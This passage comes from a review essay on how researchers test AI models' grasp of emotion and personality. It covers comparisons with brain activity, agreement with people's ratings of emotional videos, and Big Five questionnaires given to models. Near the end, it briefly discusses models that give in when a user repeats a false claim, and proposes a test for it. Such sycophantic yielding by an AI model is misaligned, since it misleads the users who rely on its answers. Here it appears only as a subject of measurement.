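Another possibility is that Qwen2-VL's choices contain more information than people's ratings about what the videos show. The brain responds to objects and movement as well as to emotion, and some of the areas where Qwen2-VL did best process visual information. Ratings of fear or joy leave out most of that information. A fairer test would first account for the objects, scenes and motion in each clip, then check whether the model's emotional dimensions still predicted brain activity better than people's ratings did.

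The choice of videos adds further doubt. The similarity comparison used only videos whose brain responses another program could predict well, and the paper gives their number as 100 in one sentence and 1,000 in another. The methods section doesn't describe the information that program used. If it used Qwen2-VL's dimensions, the selection would have favoured Qwen2-VL. The significance tests also treat the videos as fixed, so their results apply more to these clips than to emotional videos in general.

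Du and colleagues also attribute Qwen2-VL's lead over Llama to learning from images. But the models differ in size, developer and training, and only Qwen2-VL received the videos. Giving Qwen2-VL the captions instead would show how much of its lead came from the videos.

A newer study gives little reason to expect a general advantage for models. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from both people and models, which removes the difference in task. Two groups, of 34 and 42 people, used a joystick to rate three short animated films as they watched. One group rated how strongly the characters' thoughts and intentions came across, and the other rated valence. Three small models with published weights rated still frames from the films on the same scales.

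The correlation between models and people averaged 0.43 for valence and 0.27 for mental states, after adjustment for people's slower responses. The models generally agreed more closely with one another than with people, which is a reason for caution about using one model as the standard for another. For two of the models, adding descriptions of earlier scenes generally helped or made little difference.

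In one film, *The Present*, the models' ratings predicted activity in more brain regions than human ratings did. In another, *Partly Cloudy*, human ratings of valence predicted activity in more regions than any model's did. Huang and colleagues warn that these counts don't show which ratings predict better, because the study tested each set against chance and not against the others. The human ratings may also have matched the scanned viewers poorly, since the raters were students of about 20 and the viewers were on average 12 or 13. The models were prompted to rate the valence of the visible characters. If the students rated their own feelings instead, the human and model ratings measured different things.

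### Agreement by category and by video

Asanuma and colleagues tested directly whether models predict what viewers report feeling. They used the 2017 ratings and those from the Japanese study. In the Japanese study, 166 people watched clips of about 15 seconds with sound and rated how well one or two emotion words matched their own feelings, not the characters'. Four people rated each of the 80 words.

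The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to estimate the ratings for both sets. For the 2017 videos, they also tested GPT-4.1 and Molmo, a small open model, using six frames from each clip. They compared each model with people in four ways:

- They correlated the model's ratings of each video with people's and averaged the results.
- They correlated the two dissimilarity matrices.
- They removed the labels from the matrices and had a program pair the videos so that the distances agreed as closely as possible. They then counted how often it paired a video with itself.
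- They counted how often the program paired a video with one from the same emotional category, using ten categories based on human ratings.

If the program pairs a kitten video with a puppy video, for instance, the pairing probably gets the category right but the video wrong.

| Comparison | Ratings of each video | Dissimilarity matrices | Same video | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese data: two groups of people | 0.31 | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
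| Japanese data: Gemini and people | 0.37 | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Japanese data: chance | about 0 | about 0 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |
| 2017 data: Gemini and people | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 54.6% |
| 2017 data: GPT-4.1 and people | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.8% | 45.8% |
| 2017 data: Molmo and people | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| 2017 data: chance | about 0 | about 0 | 0.2% | 15.6% |

Comparing Gemini with people at predicting the Japanese ratings of individual videos is unfair to the people. Gemini scored 0.37 and another group of people 0.31, but each human group averaged only two ratings per word, while Gemini's score used the average of all four. The standard formula puts the highest possible score at about 0.69, well above Gemini's.

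The gap is clearer in the matrices, where the same formula gives a ceiling of about 0.96 and Gemini scores 0.56. Asanuma and colleagues consider this comparison informative because people and models may use an emotion word differently and still agree about which videos feel alike. When the program compared Gemini with people, it matched only 13 of the 550 Japanese videos with themselves, against 90 when it compared the two human groups. Gemini did much better on categories, so it distinguished broad groups of feelings better than the feelings within each group, much as a crude system can separate animals from objects without ordering the animals.

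Gemini often failed on clips where the feeling depended on how events fit together. When someone on a sledge narrowly missed a car, people mostly reported relief, but Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. When a teammate ignored an athlete's high-five, people reported awkwardness, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. When a man kissed a pregnant woman and then repeatedly pushed her against a wall, people reported negative emotions, but Gemini predicted romantic and sexual ones. Single frames from these clips could well look cheerful or romantic.

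The errors could come from misreading the events or from misjudging how people react to them. A tester could distinguish the two by asking the model what happened, what each person in the clip felt, and what a viewer would feel. A model that describes the near miss correctly but still predicts amusement has misjudged the viewer's reaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 are several generations old, so newer models may not make the same mistakes.

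### From textbook facts to voices and faces

A good score on questions about emotion doesn't guarantee a good score on clips. In *EmotionHallucer*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models with pairs of questions, one based on a true statement and the other on a false version of it. One false statement was that anxiety is the expectation that something good might happen. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

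Accuracy was highest on facts from a psychology textbook. It was lower for images than for text, and lower still for audio and video. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 75% of the textbook pairs right, but only 33% of the pairs about emotions in real reviews, pictures, recordings and films.

The format changed along with the task, so the results don't show that sound and video caused the decline. The textbook questions test knowledge of definitions, theories and research findings, while most of the others ask what someone in a particular example expresses. The reviews are also text, but models did much worse on them than on the textbook questions, so at least part of the drop came from the change of task. Presenting the same scenes as transcripts, still pictures, sound and full video would isolate the effect of format.

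Researchers can also look for a link between words and pictures inside a model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares a model's internal patterns for six emotions in text and in images. It uses five emotions to line up the two sets of patterns, then checks whether the sixth falls in the right place. The emotions can relate to one another in the same way in both sets even when the individual patterns don't match. But six emotions are again a very small set, so the test can't show whether a model that links the word "fear" to frightening pictures also distinguishes envy from contempt in both text and images.

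### Cultural differences

Most of the 2017 videos came from Western sources, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that both the videos and the models' training data may be culturally biased. The models' agreement with the 2017 ratings is therefore weak evidence about viewers elsewhere.

Gemini's matrices agreed about equally well with the Japanese and the 2017 ratings (0.558 and 0.555), but this doesn't show that it predicts ratings from both cultures equally well. The studies used different videos, emotion words and rating methods, and only the Japanese clips had sound. The noise ceiling for the 2017 data is also unknown, because individual ratings are not public. On ratings of each video, Gemini did much better with the 2017 data, which could be due to culture or to any of the other differences between the studies.

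Knowing facts about a culture is different from predicting its members' reactions. One statement in the benchmark by Xing and colleagues is that Japanese people consider it inappropriate to show negative emotion to someone of high status. A model could recall this and still predict an American audience's reaction when asked about a Japanese one. The statement also concerns what people show, which may differ from what they feel.

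A direct test would show the same clips to people in both countries, with enough raters in each to calculate a separate noise ceiling. The clips should come from both countries, so that neither group has an advantage in understanding the situations. The tester would then ask the model to predict each audience's reactions, once in English and once in Japanese. If its predictions change with the language of the question but not with the audience, the change is not evidence that the model knows how the audiences differ.

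## Testing knowledge of personality

Personality traits, unlike emotions, are lasting tendencies, such as being talkative or anxious in many situations over many years. Psychologists often summarize them as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually measure these traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well short statements describe them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, but a model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's.

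### Four explanations of one answer

The BFI-44, a common Big Five questionnaire, asks people whether they see themselves as someone who "is talkative". If a model agrees, any of four things could explain its answer.

| What the model has | How it could lead to "agree" | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how traits go together in people | The model has already agreed that it is outgoing, and outgoing people tend to be talkative | Have it predict which answers go together across many people |
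| Ability to judge someone from evidence | Its earlier replies in the conversation were long, and an observer would call their writer talkative | Have it rate strangers from what they say or do |
| Ability to play a character | It is playing a friendly assistant, and such a character would agree | Assign it a character and check whether its behaviour changes too |
| A stable disposition of its own | It writes at length in most situations | Compare its answer with its behaviour in many conversations |

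Only a stable disposition would make the answer a reliable guide to the model's other conversations.

### How traits go together in people

Tests of how traits correlate come closest to a representational test. When several hundred people fill in a questionnaire, the correlations between its items form a table much like a dissimilarity matrix, and a tester can compare this table with one from a model. But the human table shows how people's self-descriptions vary together, not how similar people think the items are.

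Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, predicted such a table from sentence embeddings. The network they started with handled opposites badly, placing "I am the life of the party" about as close to "I keep in the background" (0.35) as to "I make friends easily" (0.32). They first trained it to separate contradictory sentences, then fine-tuned it on 74,339 correlations between questionnaire items. In a preregistered test, they compared its predictions for 246 new items with the answers of 387 people.

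In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) fine-tuned a similar network and used it to map 4,452 items and 459 scales (groups of items that measure one trait). They checked the network's predictions against five sets of human data.

| Correlation between predicted and human correlations | Single items | Scales |
|---|---|---|
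| Hommel and Arslan, pilot study | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Hommel and Arslan, new items | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Wulff and Mata, items used in training | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Wulff and Mata, items not used in training | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Wulff and Mata's drop from 0.96 to 0.64 shows how much a score can depend on human answers that the network has already seen. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Hommel and Arslan's, because they predicted only the strength of each correlation, not its direction. Hommel and Arslan's network predicted both, and got the sign wrong for 16% of the correlations it predicted to be negative and 19% of those it predicted to be positive. Its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.75 for items about work to 0.34 for items about attitudes, partly because attitude items correlate only weakly with one another, which leaves less to predict.

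Many of the correlations behind these impressive scores can be predicted with little knowledge of people. A talkative person will probably deny being quiet, simply because of what the words mean. *semanticfa* (2026) summarizes several studies in which grouping items by meaning largely recovered the traits that established questionnaires were designed to measure. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025) ask whether the wording of a questionnaire imposes its own structure on people's answers. A tester can reduce the problem by separately scoring pairs of items that measure different traits. Keeping things tidy doesn't by definition imply worrying a lot or a little, so predicting how the two correlate takes some knowledge of people.

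Chat models can also estimate the correlations directly. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, 254 laypeople and 272 academics to estimate the correlations for 249 pairs of items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Both models did better than the vast majority of individual laypeople and academics. But the academics' median estimates were more accurate than the models' on most measures. Each of those medians combined estimates from at least 18 academics, while each model was run only three times, so averaging removed more of the academics' errors.

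### From group patterns to one person

A model can reproduce how traits correlate across people and still predict an individual's answers badly. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave models people's Big Five answers and had them predict the same people's answers on other scales. The correlations between scales in the models' predictions accounted for more than 89% of the variation in the human correlations, substantially more than similarity in wording did. This is better evidence of knowledge about people, but the measure doesn't detect exaggeration. If three pairs of traits correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in a model's predictions, the match is 100%, even though the model's correlations are three times as strong. A tester should therefore also check how far each prediction is from that person's real answers.

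Testing whether models can judge people's personalities from their own words requires different evidence. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) found that traits estimated from people's text correlated with their own scores at 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for BERT. Schoenegger and colleagues cite later work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five from social media posts. They also cite a study of recorded video interviews in which language models did about as well as specialized systems, but unevenly across traits.

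### When observers disagree

The right standard for checking judgments of personality is uncertain. A questionnaire records how people see themselves, but their friends may see them differently. Someone can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, so a friend and a colleague can disagree without either being wrong.

Observers disagree even when they see the same evidence. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate language models' replies on five traits, such as caution and wordiness. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's score was the average of about 37 ratings, but noise still limited any other measure's correlation with the scores to a maximum of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

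Strangers may also share an error, such as mistaking shyness for coldness, and adding more raters would not correct it. A tester can therefore collect ratings from the person being rated, friends and strangers, and compare the model with the group that had the same evidence as the model.

### The case for questionnaires as measures of models

Serapio-García and colleagues gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and also prompted them to take on particular traits. Their work is part of a literature that treats the scores as measures of a model's traits. The case for doing so is that a model tends to produce much the same profile each time, different models produce different profiles, and items about the same trait receive similar answers. Psychologists look for the same signs when they check questionnaires meant for people. If the scores also predicted behaviour, a tester could learn in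 minutes how cautious or agreeable a model would be.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found some support for the first part of this argument. It compared six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. After the training, five of six traits varied significantly less between runs. The Big Five scores were also more closely related to self-regulation (the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals), mostly in the directions found in people.

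### The case against

Consistent answers can come from habits unrelated to the trait. Contreras cites research in which models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content, gave socially desirable answers, or changed their answers when researchers reworded the items or reordered the options. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "is talkative" and to "tends to be quiet". Reverse-coding turns the second answer into a 2, and the average is 3, so the model appears moderately extraverted even though it agreed with two opposite statements.

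The more serious objection is that the scores may not predict behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing rewards against penalties. In another, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, when chance would give 50%. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

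The percentages for single models are hard to interpret because the researchers calculated them from repeated runs of the same model. A model with a perfectly stable disposition would give the same answers and take the same risks every time, so there would be no variation to correlate. Psychologists ask whether more extraverted people take more risks than less extraverted ones, and the equivalent comparison is between different models.

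Contreras made that comparison with 25 models. Because human traits might not suit models, he wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits, but their correlation with people's ratings of the models' replies averaged only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded.

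Models' self-descriptions agreed best with human ratings on wordiness (0.40), though with only 25 models the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as wordier did not reliably write more words (0.12), so a model's answer to "is talkative" is doubtful evidence even of how long its replies are.

Contreras also measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, and the models' order was unrelated to their order on the direct items (a correlation of −0.07). His behavioural test is also limited, because it used only 20 prompts, four for each trait.

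### Standard questionnaires and real requests

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real-life requests, including conversations with chatbots and letters to an advice column. One was about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Each request had five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires on personality and values. A reply counted as an example of a trait if people who scored higher on that trait tended to identify with the reply.

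Song and colleagues calculated the probability of each reply for eight models with published weights. They ranked each model's traits and values by these probabilities and compared the rankings with those from standard questionnaires. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
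| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much more closely than with the replies. The averages are more informative than the results for single models, because with only five traits to rank, a random order would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24.

The gap may be partly because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The models identified the trait behind BFI-44 items well (an F1 of 0.83) but rarely did so for the realistic replies (0.09 for traits and values together). Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The traits then explained 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%. This supports their explanation, but the new wording also describes a more extreme habit,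 and people might answer it less consistently too. Having people answer both versions would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

In people, the questionnaires did help predict which replies a new group would identify with, so the two methods are somewhat related. But those people were again describing themselves, whereas the models' scores came from how likely they were to produce a reply. A study could separate the effect of the task from the difference between people and models by asking models which replies match their thinking and asking people to write their own replies.

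### Playing a character

A model that plays a character well might change its questionnaire answers, its behaviour or both. When Han, Kocielnik and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they did not consistently defer more often to a user's opinion on moral dilemmas. An agreeable person can be kind without changing a moral view, so the dilemmas may be a poor test of agreeableness. Telling models to be self-controlled likewise raised their self-regulation scores but did not reliably affect their risk-taking in the card task.

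Song and colleagues found a similar gap with characters defined by age, sex, education or politics. They compared how these characters changed the models' scores on ten values with real differences between groups in a European survey, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for replies giving advice about everyday problems. Relative to the spread of each profile, the questionnaire changes were also more than three times as large as the real differences. The models evidently contained some information about how these groups describe their values, but their questionnaire answers exaggerated the differences and their advice did not reflect them.

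### Vignettes, conversations and repeated choices

Richer material could test how a model judges people and how it behaves more directly than one-line statements do, though each kind of material suits a different question. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends behavioural tests that resemble the tasks models perform in use.

Vignettes, or short descriptions of a situation, can separate an action from the reason for it. One person might leave a party early because crowds are tiring, and another because they have a train to catch. A model that rates both as introverted has judged only the action. However, vignettes don't fully solve the problem of self-description, since Contreras reports that in earlier work they only narrowed the gap between models' answers and behaviour.

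Conversations also show how a person treats others. A tester could write dialogues in which two speakers discuss the same subject but differ in warmth, while a third is as warm as one of them but discusses something else. People and models could then make a triplet judgment from the same text by choosing the two speakers most alike in character. A tester could also record actors reading the same words confidently or hesitantly. No published similarity test of personality appears to use such recordings.

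*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a test based on personal blogs. The model receives some of a blogger's statements about their own behaviour and answers a multiple-choice question about another statement that the researchers withheld. The correct answer is something the blogger wrote, so observers don't need to agree on a trait. But bloggers choose what to mention, and the model may guess correctly from their age or job rather than their personality. The project also includes 78 scenario experiments from social science.

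Testing a model's own dispositions requires observing its choices over many turns. To test whether it gives in to pressure, a simulated user could repeat a false claim ten times in different words, and the tester could record when the model first accepts it. The test would have to cover many subjects, because a model might resist on arithmetic but give in on history. If models' behaviour in any two situations correlated at 0.2, an average over four situations would have a reliability of only 0.50 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and reaching 0.80 would take 16 situations.
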